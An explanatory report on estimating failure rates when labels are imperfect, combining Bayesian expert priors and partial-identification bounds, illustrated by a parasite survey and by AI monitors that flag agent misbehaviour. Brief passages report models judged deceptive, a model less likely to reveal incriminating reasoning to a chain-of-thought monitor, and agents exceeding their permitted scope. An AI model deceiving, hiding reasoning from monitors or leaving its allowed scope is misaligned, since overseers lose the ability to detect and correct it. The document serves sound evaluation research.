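# Using expert priors to estimate error rates that evaluation data cannot identify

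## Why evaluation results alone cannot reveal error rates

Estimating error rates without a gold standard, a label that everyone is willing to treat as true, is an old problem in medical statistics and a newer one in AI evaluation. Researchers may want to know how common a condition is, such as an infection in a population or a kind of failure among an AI model's outputs, but have only an imperfect way to detect it. A gold standard either does not exist or costs too much to obtain for every case. The results alone then cannot establish how common the condition is or how many cases the detection method misses. One remedy is to ask experts which values are plausible and combine their answers with the results using Bayes' theorem, the probability rule for updating beliefs with data. Epidemiologists have done this since the 1990s.

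In an invented but typical case, a developer runs an AI agent (a language model that carries out multi-step tasks with software tools) on 5,000 tasks and keeps a transcript of each run. A second model reads the transcripts and flags 100 of them, or 2%, as showing the agent doing something it had no permission to do. The developer wants to know how often the agent actually fails in this way.

The share of responses that a monitor flags depends on the monitor's mistakes as well as on the model's behaviour, and the two are hard to separate. Developers often publish such figures. In its 2025 system card for GPT-5 (the safety document that accompanies a model's release), OpenAI reported that an automated monitor had flagged about 2.1% of the model's responses as deceptive, but this may not be the actual rate of deception.

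### One number, three unknowns

The judge is whatever labels the cases, such as a human rater, an AI model or a medical test. Three quantities determine how many cases it flags. The prevalence π is the true share of cases that have the condition; for an AI system, this is the failure rate. The sensitivity S is the probability that the judge flags a true failure. The specificity C is the probability that it does not flag a non-failure. The judge therefore misses a share 1 − S of the failures and raises false alarms on a share 1 − C of the non-failures.

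A flag can come about in two ways. With probability π the run is a failure, and the judge flags it with probability S. With probability 1 − π the run is fine, and the judge flags it anyway with probability 1 − C. Adding the two gives the expected flag rate p:

p = πS + (1 − π)(1 − C)

The evaluation supplies p = 0.02 and nothing more. Very different worlds fit that number (counts rounded):

| Sensitivity S | Specificity C | Failure rate π | Failures in 5,000 runs | Missed failures | False alarms |
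|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2% | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 4% | 200 | 100 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 20% | 1,000 | 900 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.99 | about 1.3% | 63 | 13 | 49 |
| any | 0.98 | 0% | 0 | 0 | 100 |

If a judge flags 2% of an agent's runs, it could be catching one failure in ten with no false alarms, which would mean the agent fails on 20% of its tasks. The same result could also occur if the agent never fails and the judge wrongly flags 2% of faultless runs.

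Unknown error rates are especially problematic when few tasks are flagged. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports 34 flags for severe misbehaviour in 54,218 simulated coding tasks, or 0.063%, compared with 73 for the earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol. A false-alarm rate of 0.063% would account for all 34. The comparison between the models is also uncertain because it assumes that the monitor works equally well on both. The monitor reads the model's chain of thought, the reasoning that the model writes out before acting, and OpenAI found Astra less likely than Sol to put incriminating information there. If the monitor caught Astra's failures a little under half as often as Sol's, the number of flags would have fallen by this much with no change in behaviour. Other tests in the system card suggest a real improvement, but the flag counts alone cannot establish one.

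Collecting more transcripts would not identify the error rates. With 5,000 transcripts, sampling error leaves the underlying flag rate somewhere between about 1.6% and 2.4%. With 500,000 and the same share of flags, the range would shrink to about 1.96% to 2.04%, but every row of the table would still fit the data because every row predicts a flag rate of exactly 2%.

Statisticians call a quantity identified if unlimited data of the kind collected would determine it. *A general theory of identification* (Basse and Bojinov, 2020) gives the usual formal definition, which is that different values of the quantity must imply different distributions of the data. Here, failure rates of 0%, 4% and 20% can all imply the same distribution, so the failure rate π is not identified. The values of π that fit the observed frequencies and the stated assumptions equally well form its identified set. With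 no assumptions, this set runs from 0% to 100%, because a judge that flags 2% of everything at random (S = 0.02, C = 0.98) fits any failure rate. If we assume that the judge raises no false alarms and catches at least half the failures, the set shrinks to between 2% and 4%.

Suppose an analyst cannot rule out that the judge flags at random. Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026) prove in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* that any method whose 95% intervals contain the true failure rate 95% of the time, whatever that rate is, must then return the entire range from 0% to 100% at least 90% of the time. This holds at every sample size.

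### The Rogan-Gladen correction

Anyone who does know S and C can solve the formula for π:

π = (p + C − 1) / (S + C − 1)

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan-Gladen correction, after Rogan and Gladen's *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978), which showed that the frequency of positive tests is a bad estimate of prevalence. The numerator is the overall flag rate minus the false-alarm rate. The denominator is the rate at which the judge flags failures minus the false-alarm rate. With S = 0.8 and C = 0.99, the running example gives 0.01 / 0.79, or about 1.3%. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) describes the same estimator for AI judges.

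The formula is undefined when S = 1 − C, because the denominator is then zero. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues explain in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* that such a judge flags failures and non-failures equally often, so its verdicts carry no information about prevalence. This can happen with AI judges. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) inserted single faults into correct runs of a simulated customer-support agent, so it was certain which of the 400 runs were faulty. Four of the six kinds of fault left the agent's final reply unchanged. A judge that saw only the customer's request and the reply flagged 34% to 76% of these faults, depending on the kind, but it flagged the matching fault-free runs just as often.

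The correction can also produce impossible values. In April 2020 researchers tested 3,330 residents of Santa Clara County, California, for coronavirus antibodies and found 50 positives, or 1.5%. In *Bayesian analysis of tests with unknown specificity and sensitivity*, Gelman and Carpenter (2020) calculate that the prevalence would be 1.3% if S = 0.8 and C = 0.995. If C is below 0.985, the estimate is negative. A negative estimate does at least show that the assumed S and C cannot both be right for the cases at hand.

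Error rates measured on other cases may not apply to the cases at hand. Lewis and Torgerson (2012), in *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals*, stress that a test's accuracy depends on the population being tested. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) makes a similar point about AI judges. Their error rates can depend on the transcripts they read, so an analyst cannot in general carry those rates from one agent to another. Error rates also depend on the kind of failure. When Mohammadi showed the same model every step of each run and told it to check them all, the model flagged every fault that left the reply unchanged and none of 100 clean runs, but only 18% of the cases in which the agent had added an invented promise to its reply.

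OpenAI met a similar problem with its monitor. In the GPT-5.5 system card of April 2026, OpenAI reported 97.6% sensitivity on 21 real transcripts that its staff had labelled as severe. The researchers then deleted each transcript's category of misbehaviour from the monitor's instructions, to imitate a kind of failure that nobody had thought of. Fewer than half of the severe cases still received a severe rating. The monitor's sensitivity to future failures therefore depends on how many of them are of a familiar kind.

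Published accuracy figures may not include both sensitivity and specificity. For the GPT-5 monitor, OpenAI reported a sensitivity of 84% and a precision of 81%, both estimated on an internal dataset. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, and it cannot replace specificity because it depends on the proportion of deceptive cases in the dataset. If more than about a tenth of that dataset was deceptive, the two figures imply a false-alarm rate above 2.1%, which is more than the monitor's entire flag rate on realistic traffic. In that case, the sensitivity and the implied false-alarm rate cannot both hold for that traffic.

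*ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) applies the correction to agents. Its 30 computer-security tasks could be completed only by leaving the permitted scope, so completing one proved a violation. An AI judge read the transcripts of the uncompleted tasks. An expert checked 100 of these transcripts without seeing the judge's verdicts, which gave S = 100% and C = 90.5%. For Claude Opus 4.8, the correction lowered the estimated violation rate from 30.0% to 22.6%. For a weaker model, Trinity Large Thinking, the judge flagged 9.3% of the uncompleted runs, slightly less than its false-alarm rate of 9.5%. The formula therefore gives a negative rate for those runs, which is counted as zero, and the corrected violation rate falls from 13.3% to 4.4%, the rate proved by completed tasks alone.

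These results depend heavily on the audit. On an earlier labelled sample (cases with both the judge's verdict and a gold-standard label), the same judge had a specificity of only 65.4%, mostly because of transcripts on which the human annotators also disagreed. With that figure, the formula gives a negative estimate for the uncompleted runs of six of the eight models. The sensitivity of 100% is also uncertain. The expert found no violation among 50 transcripts that the judge had cleared, but if 6% of all cleared transcripts hid a violation, a sample of 50 would still contain none about one time in twenty, and the sensitivity would be near 82%. Caldwell and colleagues sensibly present the corrected rates as a secondary check on their main results.

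This report follows the medical convention of calling the problem being tested for "positive", so a positive is a failure. Some papers on AI judges instead call a correct answer "positive". *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) does this, so its "sensitivity" is the probability that the judge passes a correct answer, which this report calls specificity. Confusing the two conventions can badly distort the estimated failure rate. The paper's example is a judge that accepts 90% of correct answers and rejects 70% of incorrect ones, so S = 0.7 and C = 0.9 in this report's terms. If this judge rejects 30% of all answers, the estimated failure rate is 33%, but swapping S and C by mistake gives 0%.

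### Counting unknowns

*Bayesian Estimation of Disease Prevalence and the Parameters of Diagnostic Tests* (Joseph, Gyorkos and Coupal, 1995) compares the number of unknown quantities with the number of frequencies that can vary independently. With one judge, there are three unknowns (π, S and C) but only one free frequency, since the number of flagged cases fixes the number of unflagged ones. Two judges who label the same cases produce four counts: both flag, only the first flags, only the second flags, and neither flags. The total fixes one of the four, which leaves three free, but there are now five unknowns because each judge has its own sensitivity and specificity.

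Even the count of five unknowns depends on assuming conditional independence, meaning that once the truth about a case is fixed, one judge's errors do not depend on the other's. The probability that both judges flag a true failure is then S₁S₂. Without this assumption, the analyst needs two more unknowns, one for the judges' tendency to miss the same failures and one for their tendency to raise the same false alarms, which makes seven. With the assumption, adding a third judge gives seven unknowns and seven free frequencies. Adding a second group of cases with a different failure rate, instead of a third judge, also makes the two numbers equal.

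Lewis and Torgerson consider the assumption defensible only for tests that rely on different biology. AI judges seldom differ in a comparable way, because developers train them on similar data with similar methods. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) measured the errors of ten AI judges and found an average correlation of 0.21 between pairs, which means the ten provide about as much information as 3.5 independent judges. Chen and colleagues show that no number of judges can identify the failure rate without some restriction on how the judges' errors depend on each other.

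### Priors, posteriors and the beta distribution

Bayesian methods use prior beliefs to supply the information that the data lack. A prior is a probability distribution over the unknown quantities before taking the data into account, and the posterior is the distribution afterwards. Bayes' theorem multiplies the prior probability of each combination of π, S and C by the probability of seeing 100 flags if that combination were true, then rescales the results to add up to one. Combinations that predict a flag rate far from 2% lose nearly all their probability. Combinations that predict exactly 2% are all multiplied by the same number, so their probabilities relative to one another don't change. Someone who starts out thinking that a perfect judge and a 2% failure rate are three times as plausible as S = 0.1, C = 1 and a 20% failure rate will still think so whether they see 5,000 transcripts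 or five million.

Priors for rates usually take the form of a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves on the range from 0 to 1. The density of beta(a, b) at a value θ is proportional to θ^(a−1)(1 − θ)^(b−1), and its mean is a/(a + b). Joseph and colleagues treat beta(a, b) as worth about as much as a past sample of a + b cases, a of them positive. An expert who gives beta(8, 2) for a judge's sensitivity is in effect claiming to remember ten failures, of which the judge caught eight. The mean is 80%, and 95% of the probability lies between about 52% and 97%. Beta(80, 20) has the same mean but is equivalent to about a hundred remembered failures, so its range narrows to about 72% to 87%. New data update the prior by adding the number of failures caught to a and the number missed to b. If a labelled sample contains 20 failures and the judge caught 12, beta(8, 2) becomes beta(20, 10).

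Beta(1, 1) is a flat prior, meaning it treats every value as equally likely. *A Tale of Two Error Categories* (2026) uses it for the sensitivity and specificity of AI judges, and uses Beta(1, 0.5), which favours values near 1, for human judges. That study also has human labels for its items, so the flat priors have little effect on its estimates. The running example has no such labels, and a flat prior on S would express the substantive opinion that the judge is as likely as not to miss more than half of all failures.

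An analyst with 100 flags and no labels has four options. The first is to take a Bayesian approach, getting full priors for π, S and C from experts and accepting a posterior that depends on them. Second, an analyst who distrusts such priors can report only the bounds that defensible assumptions allow, however wide. The third option, where possible, is to collect more information, either by getting gold-standard labels for some transcripts or by changing the study design so that the unknowns become identified. Fourth, the analyst can ask the experts only for beliefs they can defend, leave the rest open, and report the worst answer compatible with those beliefs.

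## The case for expert priors: estimating error rates without a gold standard

To estimate a single failure rate from 100 flags, an analyst has to assume values for the judge's sensitivity and specificity. Many analysts treat the judge as perfect, so the failure rate equals the flag rate. Others take a single value for each from an earlier study. Advocates of expert priors argue that both choices are already priors, and overconfident ones. Setting sensitivity to 80% puts all the probability on exactly 80% and none on 79% or 81%, but nobody knows a judge's sensitivity that precisely.

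### Fixed error rates as priors

Joseph and colleagues present the Bayesian method as a generalisation of the usual correction. An analyst who is certain of S and C can enter them as fixed values, which they call "degenerate" priors, and get almost the same answer as the usual correction gives, while one who is unsure can enter a range.

Greenland (2010), in *Relaxation Penalties and Priors for Plausible Modeling of Nonidentified Bias Sources*, shows how much the choice can matter, using a study of sudden infant death syndrome (the unexplained death of a baby). Of 775 mothers whose babies had died, 173 reported taking antibiotics during pregnancy, compared with 134 of 797 other mothers. The odds ratio, which is the odds of reported use in the first group divided by the odds in the second, is 1.42, with a 95% interval from 1.11 to 1.83. This interval is valid for actual antibiotic use only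 if every mother remembered correctly, an assumption Greenland calls "an extreme prior which no one holds". The evidence of a link between antibiotics and higher risk may therefore be weaker than it looks.

Greenland replaced the assumption of perfect memory with ranges, one of which was that between 5% and 20% of the comparison mothers who reported no antibiotics had taken some. The estimate fell to 1.19 and the interval widened to between 0.37 and 3.42, which is compatible with a strong protective link, a strong harmful one or none. Both analyses used the same counts of mothers, so the first interval was narrower only because that analysis assumed perfect memory. The assumption was also a poor one. Researchers who checked a sample of medical records found a prescription for only 50 of the 84 mothers who had reported taking antibiotics, though the records may have missed some.

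Even small errors matter when the condition is rare. Laliberté, Joseph and Gold (2015), in *A Bayesian Approach to Latent Class Modeling*, discuss estimates of schizophrenia in Quebec from insurance records. Earlier researchers had treated every recorded diagnosis as correct and everyone without one as healthy, and their estimates ranged from 0.59% to 1.46%. If 1% of people have a recorded diagnosis and the records are right 99.5% of the time for both the ill and the healthy, the true figure is only 0.5%. Laliberté and colleagues planned to check diagnoses against hospital charts but still intended to enter S and C as distributions, because checking a limited number of patients does not determine either value exactly.

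When the data do not identify a model, the standard advice is to simplify the model until they do, for instance by fixing S and C. Gustafson (2005), in *On Model Expansion, Model Contraction, Identifiability and Prior Information*, questions whether this is always wise. If the simplification is false, it hides the identification problem and gives the analyst a wrong estimate with a narrow interval.

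### Lindley's remark

The statistician Dennis Lindley dismissed the objection that no method can estimate a quantity that the data do not identify. He wrote in 1971 that "unidentifiability causes no real difficulty in the Bayesian approach", a sentence that *Bayesian identifiability* (San Martín and González, 2010) quotes as famous.

Bayes' theorem multiplies each prior probability by the probability of the data, then rescales the results to add up to one. The rescaling works if the total is finite and above zero. With a proper prior, whose own probabilities add up to one, the total is always finite because the probability of the data is never above one. The total is also above zero unless the prior rules out the data altogether. This holds whether or not the data can identify the parameters. Methods that only look for the best-fitting values, such as maximum likelihood, cannot choose among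 the infinitely many combinations of π, S and C that fit equally well. The Bayesian method ranks those combinations by their prior probability.

San Martín (2018), in *Identifiability of structural characteristics*, discusses an example about a missing plane, which Wechsler, Izbicki and Esteves had used in 2013 to illustrate Lindley's position. Suppose that the plane has crashed in one of three regions, with prior probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. A team searches the first region, where it would have an 80% chance of finding the plane if it were there, and finds nothing. This result is equally probable whether the plane is in the second region or the third, so no number of searches of the first region can distinguish between them. Bayes' theorem still changes the probabilities of all three regions, to about 17%, 50% and 33%. The second region becomes more likely only because the first has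 become less likely. It is still one and a half times as likely as the third, because that ratio comes entirely from the prior.

Lindley was aware of this. In the fuller passage, which serves as the abstract of Gustafson's *Concluding Thoughts*, he argues that if the probability of the data does not depend on some quantity, the data do not change beliefs about that quantity given all the others. Overall beliefs about it can still change if the prior links it to something the data do inform. For an imperfect judge, the data inform the flag rate, and the prior links the flag rate to π, S and C.

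San Martín accepts the calculation but thinks Lindley's remark covers only inference. An identified quantity has a statistical meaning because it can be written as a function of the distribution of the data, while the meaning of an unidentified quantity remains ambiguous. This ambiguity is a serious problem for quantities that exist only inside a model, such as a score for a hidden ability. It is less serious for the prevalence of an infection, since a person either carries the parasite or does not, whatever the tests show.

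A proper prior always produces an estimate, even when the data cannot identify the error rates. *On the Efficacy of Bayesian Inference for Nonidentifiable Models* (Neath and Samaniego, 1997) examines when such estimates are worth having. The answer depends on how good the prior is, so the case for the method rests on examples in which experts know something useful.

### Two tests for a parasite

Joseph and colleagues worked with a survey of all Cambodian refugees who arrived in Montreal between July 1982 and February 1983. The question was how many of them carried *Strongyloides*, a parasitic roundworm that lives in the intestine. Each of 162 refugees had two tests. In a stool examination, a technician looks for the parasite under a microscope. Serology is a blood test for antibodies against it. The results were as follows:

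| | Stool positive | Stool negative |
|---|---|---|
| **Serology positive** | 38 | 87 |
| **Serology negative** | 2 | 35 |

The stool examination was positive for 40 refugees (24.7%) and serology for 125 (77.2%). The two tests' estimates of the share of refugees infected therefore differ by more than 50 percentage points.

*Bayesian Approaches to Modeling the Conditional Dependence Between Multiple Diagnostic Tests* (Dendukuri and Joseph, 2001) describes three very different situations that could have produced these counts. If the stool examination is perfect, 24.7% of the refugees are infected, and serology gives false positives for 71% of the uninfected. If serology is perfect, 77.2% are infected, and the stool examination misses 70% of them. Every refugee could even be infected, with both tests missing some cases, but this fits the counts exactly only if the tests tend to miss the same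 people.

A parasitologist would find some of these situations more believable than others. A technician who sees the worm under the microscope is rarely mistaken, but can easily miss a worm that is there. Serology is instead prone to false positives, because it can react to antibodies against another parasite or to antibodies that persist after a cure. The parasitologist would therefore expect the true prevalence to be above the stool figure and perhaps below the serology figure. The table of counts contains none of this knowledge, so an analysis that uses only the counts discards most of what is known about the problem.

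To use this knowledge, Joseph and colleagues consulted a panel at the McGill Centre for Tropical Diseases. The panel drew on published studies and clinical opinion to give a 95% range for each error rate. The researchers chose a beta distribution for each rate, with its mean at the centre of the range and a standard deviation of a quarter of the range's width. For the sensitivity of the stool examination, the range of 5% to 45% gives a mean of 25% and a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The only beta distribution with that mean and standard deviation is beta(4.44, 13.31).

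| Test | Error rate | Panel's 95% range | Prior | Equivalent number of past patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stool examination | Sensitivity | 5–45% | beta(4.44, 13.31) | 18 |
| Stool examination | Specificity | 90–100% | beta(71.25, 3.75) | 75 |
| Serology | Sensitivity | 65–95% | beta(21.96, 5.49) | 27 |
| Serology | Specificity | 35–100% | beta(4.1, 1.76) | 6 |

The last column shows how much the panel claimed to know. Its opinion about the specificity of the stool examination counts for as much as test results from 75 healthy people, while its opinion about the specificity of serology counts for only about six. Joseph and colleagues used a flat prior from 0% to 100% for the prevalence because they knew very little about the infection in this group.

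### The Gibbs sampler

Multiplying the priors by the probability of the data is easy, but the result is a function of five unknowns, with no simple formula for the prevalence alone. Joseph and colleagues therefore used the Gibbs sampler, which draws a large random sample from the posterior instead of calculating it directly.

The method takes advantage of two easy calculations. If the researchers knew who was truly infected, they could update each beta prior by adding counts to it. If they knew the prevalence and the error rates, they could work out how likely each refugee was to be infected. They know neither, so the sampler guesses one, uses it to draw the other, and repeats. With the stool examination alone, it could run like this:

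1. Start with arbitrary values, say a prevalence of 50%, a sensitivity of 25% and a specificity of 95%.
2. Guess the hidden counts. With these values, a refugee who tested positive is infected with probability πS / (πS + (1 − π)(1 − C)), which is 83%. A refugee who tested negative is infected with probability π(1 − S) / (π(1 − S) + (1 − π)C), which is 44%. The computer uses these probabilities to draw a number of infected people among the 40 positives and another among the 122 negatives. Suppose it draws 33 and 54.
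3. Update the rates as if those counts were the truth. There are now 87 infected and 75 healthy refugees, so the flat prior on prevalence becomes beta(88, 76). The test caught 33 infections and missed 54, so the prior on sensitivity becomes beta(37.44, 67.31). It cleared 68 healthy people and wrongly flagged 7, so the prior on specificity becomes beta(139.25, 10.75). The computer draws one new value from each distribution.
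4. Return to step 2 with the new values.

Joseph and colleagues ran 20,500 cycles and discarded the first 500, which might still reflect the starting values. Values that fit both the data and the priors come up most often in the remaining 20,000 cycles. The median of the 20,000 prevalence draws is the estimate, and cutting off the lowest and highest 2.5% leaves a 95% credible interval. The researchers also repeated each run from several starting points to check that the results agreed.

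With two tests, the sampler draws four hidden counts, the number of infected refugees in each cell of the table. A refugee with two positive results is infected with probability πS₁S₂ / (πS₁S₂ + (1 − π)(1 − C₁)(1 − C₂)), where π is the prevalence and S and C are each test's sensitivity and specificity. Multiplying the rates assumes that the tests are independent given infection status. A longer run approximates the same posterior more accurately but adds no information to the data and priors.

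### Results for the refugees

| Analysis | Median prevalence | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|
| Flat prior, before any data | 50% | 3–98% |
| Stool examination alone | 74% | 41–98% |
| Serology alone | 80% | 23–99% |
| Both tests | 76% | 52–91% |

The stool examination was positive for only a quarter of the refugees, but on its own it gives a prevalence estimate of 74%, because the panel believed it misses most infections. Serology alone gives a similar estimate with a much wider interval. If the specificity of serology were 35%, the bottom of the panel's range, 65% of the refugees would test positive even if none of them had the parasite, so its high positive rate is weak evidence of widespread infection.

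Using both tests gives an interval of 52% to 91% for the prevalence, considerably narrower than either test gives alone. The median sensitivity of serology rises from 81% to 89%, and that of the stool examination from 24% to 31%. The specificity of serology hardly moves, with an interval of 31% to 96% before the data and 36% to 95% after. This is because, if about three quarters of the refugees are infected, only about 39 are healthy and can provide information about false positives, and they can't be identified with certainty. Joseph and colleagues also estimated that probably at least 50 of the 87 refugees who were positive on serology alone were infected, as were around 10 of the 35 who were negative on both tests.

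Treating uncertain error rates as known can make an interval misleadingly narrow. When Joseph and colleagues fixed the sensitivity of serology at 80% and its specificity at 70%, both reasonable values, serology alone gave an interval for prevalence of 78% to 99%. This interval is 21 points wide, compared with 76 points under the panel's ranges, and it excludes the 76% they estimated from both tests together. If the two-test posterior is right, the narrow interval is more likely than not to miss the true prevalence.

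An analyst could instead repeat the correction with several pairs of fixed values. Joseph and colleagues find this unsatisfactory because it produces several answers and no guidance on how to combine them. Priors combine them by giving more weight to the pairs that experts consider more plausible. This is an improvement only if the weights deserve some trust. Joseph and colleagues recommend reporting results from a range of priors when experts disagree strongly.

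They repeated the analysis with all of the panel's ranges ten points wider, and the interval for prevalence became 41% to 91%. With all of the ranges ten points narrower, it became 58% to 94%. Most of the movement is at the lower end. Specificity cannot exceed 100%, so its range can only widen downwards, which lowers its average. Lower specificity means more false positives, so the same test results imply fewer real infections.

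### When both tests miss the same people

The analysis so far assumes that the two tests err independently, but Dendukuri and Joseph point out that they may not. Parasites are easier to find under a microscope when a person has a heavy infection, because there are more of them. If a heavy infection also makes serology more likely to be positive, both tests will tend to catch heavy infections and miss light ones.

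They allow for this by adding a covariance term, which measures how much more often the tests agree than they would by chance. Among infected people, the probability that both tests are positive becomes S₁S₂ + c, where c is the covariance. The probability that both are negative also rises by c, and the probability of each kind of disagreement falls by c. A second covariance does the same for healthy people.

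The error rates limit how large the covariance c can be. Suppose the stool examination catches 25 of 100 infected people and serology catches 80. If the tests err independently, they both catch the same 20 people and both miss the same 15, and c is 0. If serology catches everyone the stool examination catches, they both catch the same 25 and both miss the same 20, and c reaches its maximum of 0.05. Dendukuri and Joseph ruled out negative covariances because positive ones are more common in practice. They had no evidence about where c falls between 0 and its maximum, so they gave it a flat prior over that range and did the same for healthy people.

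They built a second model that represents the cause more directly. In it, each person has a hidden "intensity", such as the severity of the infection, which raises or lowers the chance of a positive result on both tests at once.

| Model for the same 162 refugees | Median prevalence | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 76% | 52–91% |
| Covariance terms | 85% | 54–99% |
| Hidden intensity | 82% | 52–98% |

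Allowing for shared errors raises the estimate by 6 to 9 points and widens the interval. One reason is that if the tests tend to miss the same people, more of the 35 refugees who were negative on both could be infected. When Dendukuri and Joseph set the covariances to their largest possible values, the median rose to 91% in the first model and 95% in the second. Assuming that the tests' errors were independent had kept the estimate lower, as fixing an error rate would.

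Allowing for correlated errors requires more prior information from the experts. Dendukuri and Joseph's rule of thumb is that an analyst needs informative priors on at least as many quantities as a conventional analysis would have to fix. For two tests, that is two of the five unknowns if the errors are independent, and four of the seven if the model includes their covariances. The refugee study just meets the requirement for correlated errors, with one informative prior for each of the four error rates.

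Dendukuri and Joseph also considered what happens when the experts disagree. The panel's range for the specificity of serology was wide because some researchers trusted the test more than others did. Under the covariance model, a pessimist who puts specificity between 35% and 70% gets an interval for prevalence of 53% to 99%, and an optimist who puts it between 70% and 100% gets 76% to 99%. Even the pessimist can conclude that at least half of the refugees were probably infected, which is useful to a health official deciding whether to screen or treat new arrivals. Perhaps the most persuasive argument for the method is that experts can agree on such a decision even when they disagree about the test.

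The conclusion is less secure than it looks, however, because both the optimist and the pessimist accept the panel's view of the stool examination. Suppose instead that the examination catches 60% of infections, well above the panel's upper limit of 45%, and has a specificity of 95%. If serology has a sensitivity of 99% and a specificity of 35%, and the two tests err independently, a prevalence of only 36% would produce almost exactly the observed counts. The panel may have had excellent reasons to exclude this possibility, but it can't be ruled out from the 162 pairs of results alone. Dendukuri and Joseph describe their method as a way of turning a given set of priors into the matching posteriors, and they acknowledge that any further step from the posterior to the truth "involves a leap of faith".

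### The same argument for AI judges

Nobody knows how many of the refugees were infected, so we can't check whether the wider intervals were better. Researchers can make this kind of check if they hide the correct answers during the analysis and look at them afterwards. Vossler, Xia and colleagues (2025) did this in *LLMs Judging LLMs* with language models that grade other models' answers. They argue that the usual practice treats AI judges as perfectly accurate and reports only the uncertainty from a limited number of questions.

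Vossler and colleagues wanted to rank models from best to worst. They used priors that favour judges whose scores are close to the true score, and they allowed for a judge grading some models more accurately than others. For three of their five benchmarks, two deliberately weak judges (Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini) graded the answers of 19 models. They counted how often a 95% interval for a model's rank contained its true rank, and compared their method with the bootstrap, which recalculates the ranking on many random resamples of the data and so captures only sampling error.

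| Benchmark | Coverage with priors on judge quality | Coverage with the bootstrap |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA (difficult science questions) | 89% | 56% |
| MMLU Pro (questions from many subjects) | 100% | 47% |
| Omni-MATH (olympiad mathematics) | 74% | 37% |

The ordinary intervals were far too narrow because they ignored uncertainty about the judges. The priors helped mainly by widening the intervals and hardly improved the rankings. On GPQA, the correlation with the true ranking was 0.92 with either method. On Omni-MATH, even the wider intervals fell well short of their intended 95% coverage.

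This is good evidence for including uncertainty about the judge, but weaker evidence for expert priors on a failure rate. Vossler and colleagues designed general-purpose priors themselves and did not consult a panel about particular judges. Ranking models is also easier than estimating their failure rates, because the order can be identified even when the rates cannot. If answers are either right or wrong, and a better-than-chance judge has the same error rates for every model, the model with more flags has more failures, whatever those error rates are.

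## The case for reporting bounds instead of a single estimate

The McGill panel's opinion of the stool examination, not the test results, ruled out a prevalence of 36% among the Cambodian refugees. Some economists and statisticians object to using opinion this way. They want the analyst to make only assumptions that a sceptical reader would accept, and to report every prevalence that fits those assumptions and the data. They do not rank the values in this identified set, because the data give no reason to prefer one to another. Economists call this approach partial identification.

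The main advantage of reporting bounds is that anyone who accepts the assumptions has to accept the result. Suppose a developer will release an agent only if it fails on fewer than 5% of its tasks. If defensible assumptions put the failure rate between 1% and 4%, the developer can release the agent without knowing where in that range the rate falls. If the limit were 3%, the developer couldn't tell from the bounds alone whether the agent meets it. A Bayesian could still calculate a probability that the rate is below 3%, but two experts with different priors would get different probabilities from the same transcripts.

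### Why agreement between judges is not enough

A developer who distrusts one AI judge may add several more and look for agreement. Chen and colleagues prove in a few lines that this alone does not narrow the range. Each case produces a pattern of verdicts, such as "the first two judges flag it and the third does not". Let p(u) be the share of all cases with pattern u, q₁(u) its share among failures and q₀(u) its share among non-failures. Then

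p(u) = πq₁(u) + (1 − π)q₀(u)

If q₁(u) and q₀(u) both equal p(u) for every pattern, the right-hand side becomes πp(u) + (1 − π)p(u), which equals p(u) for any π. Failure rates of 0%, 50% and 100% are therefore all exactly consistent with the patterns that the developer observed.

In this solution the verdicts are unrelated to the truth, but the judges may still agree most of the time. For example, three judges of online comments could all react to swear words, even if swear words were equally common in toxic and harmless comments. Assuming conditional independence would rule this out. Independent judges whose verdicts were unrelated to the truth would agree only as often as chance predicts, so any further agreement would mean that their verdicts depend on the truth. Chen and colleagues decline to assume conditional independence for language models.

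Adding the assumption that judges flag failures more often than non-failures does not narrow the identified set, which still runs from 0% to 100%. The usual formal versions of this assumption require only that judges flag failures at least as often as non-failures, so the solution above, in which the two rates are equal, still satisfies them. Requiring a strictly higher rate for failures would not help either. If an agent always fails and a judge catches 2% of failures, the flag rate is 2%, and the judge meets the stricter requirement if it would have flagged only 1% of successful runs.

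To learn anything about the failure rate, the analyst has to specify how much more often the judge flags failures than non-failures. If the judge flags at least 3% of failures and at most 1% of non-failures, an overall flag rate of 2% implies a failure rate between about 1% and 67%.

### From minimum accuracy to bounds

Chen and colleagues get useful bounds from two numbers, a minimum sensitivity a and a minimum specificity b.

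The upper bound on π is p/a. The judge flags a proportion of at least a of the failures, so flagged failures make up at least aπ of all cases. They cannot outnumber the flags, so aπ ≤ p.

For the lower bound, imagine that the judge catches every failure and raises as many false alarms as b permits. Flags then make up π + (1 − π)(1 − b) of all cases, and no permitted judge could produce more. Since p cannot exceed this amount, π is at least (p + b − 1)/b. Together:

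(p + b − 1)/b ≤ π ≤ p/a

A negative lower bound becomes 0, and an upper bound above 1 becomes 1.

In the running example, the judge flags 2% of 5,000 runs. With a = 0.5 and b = 0.99, the lower bound is 0.01/0.99, or about 1.0%, and the upper bound is 0.02/0.5, or 4.0%, so the agent failed on between about 50 and 200 runs. These assumptions cannot give a narrower range, because each value in it is consistent with some judge they allow. If the judge catches two thirds of failures and raises no false alarms, the failure rate is 3%. If it catches every failure and wrongly flags about 0.5% of the other runs, the failure rate is 1.5%.

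| Minimum sensitivity a | Minimum specificity b | Bounds on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.99 | 1.0–4.0% |
| 0.8 | 0.99 | 1.0–2.5% |
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 1.0–20% |
| 0.5 | 0.999 | 1.9–4.0% |
| 0.5 | 0.98 | 0–4.0% |

The upper bound depends only on a and the lower bound only on b, so people who disagree about how many failures the judge misses can still agree on the lower bound. Readers can also quickly substitute their own values for a and b. Sampling error widens the range a little. If the underlying flag rate could be anywhere from 1.6% to 2.4%, the bounds run from 0.6% to 4.8%.

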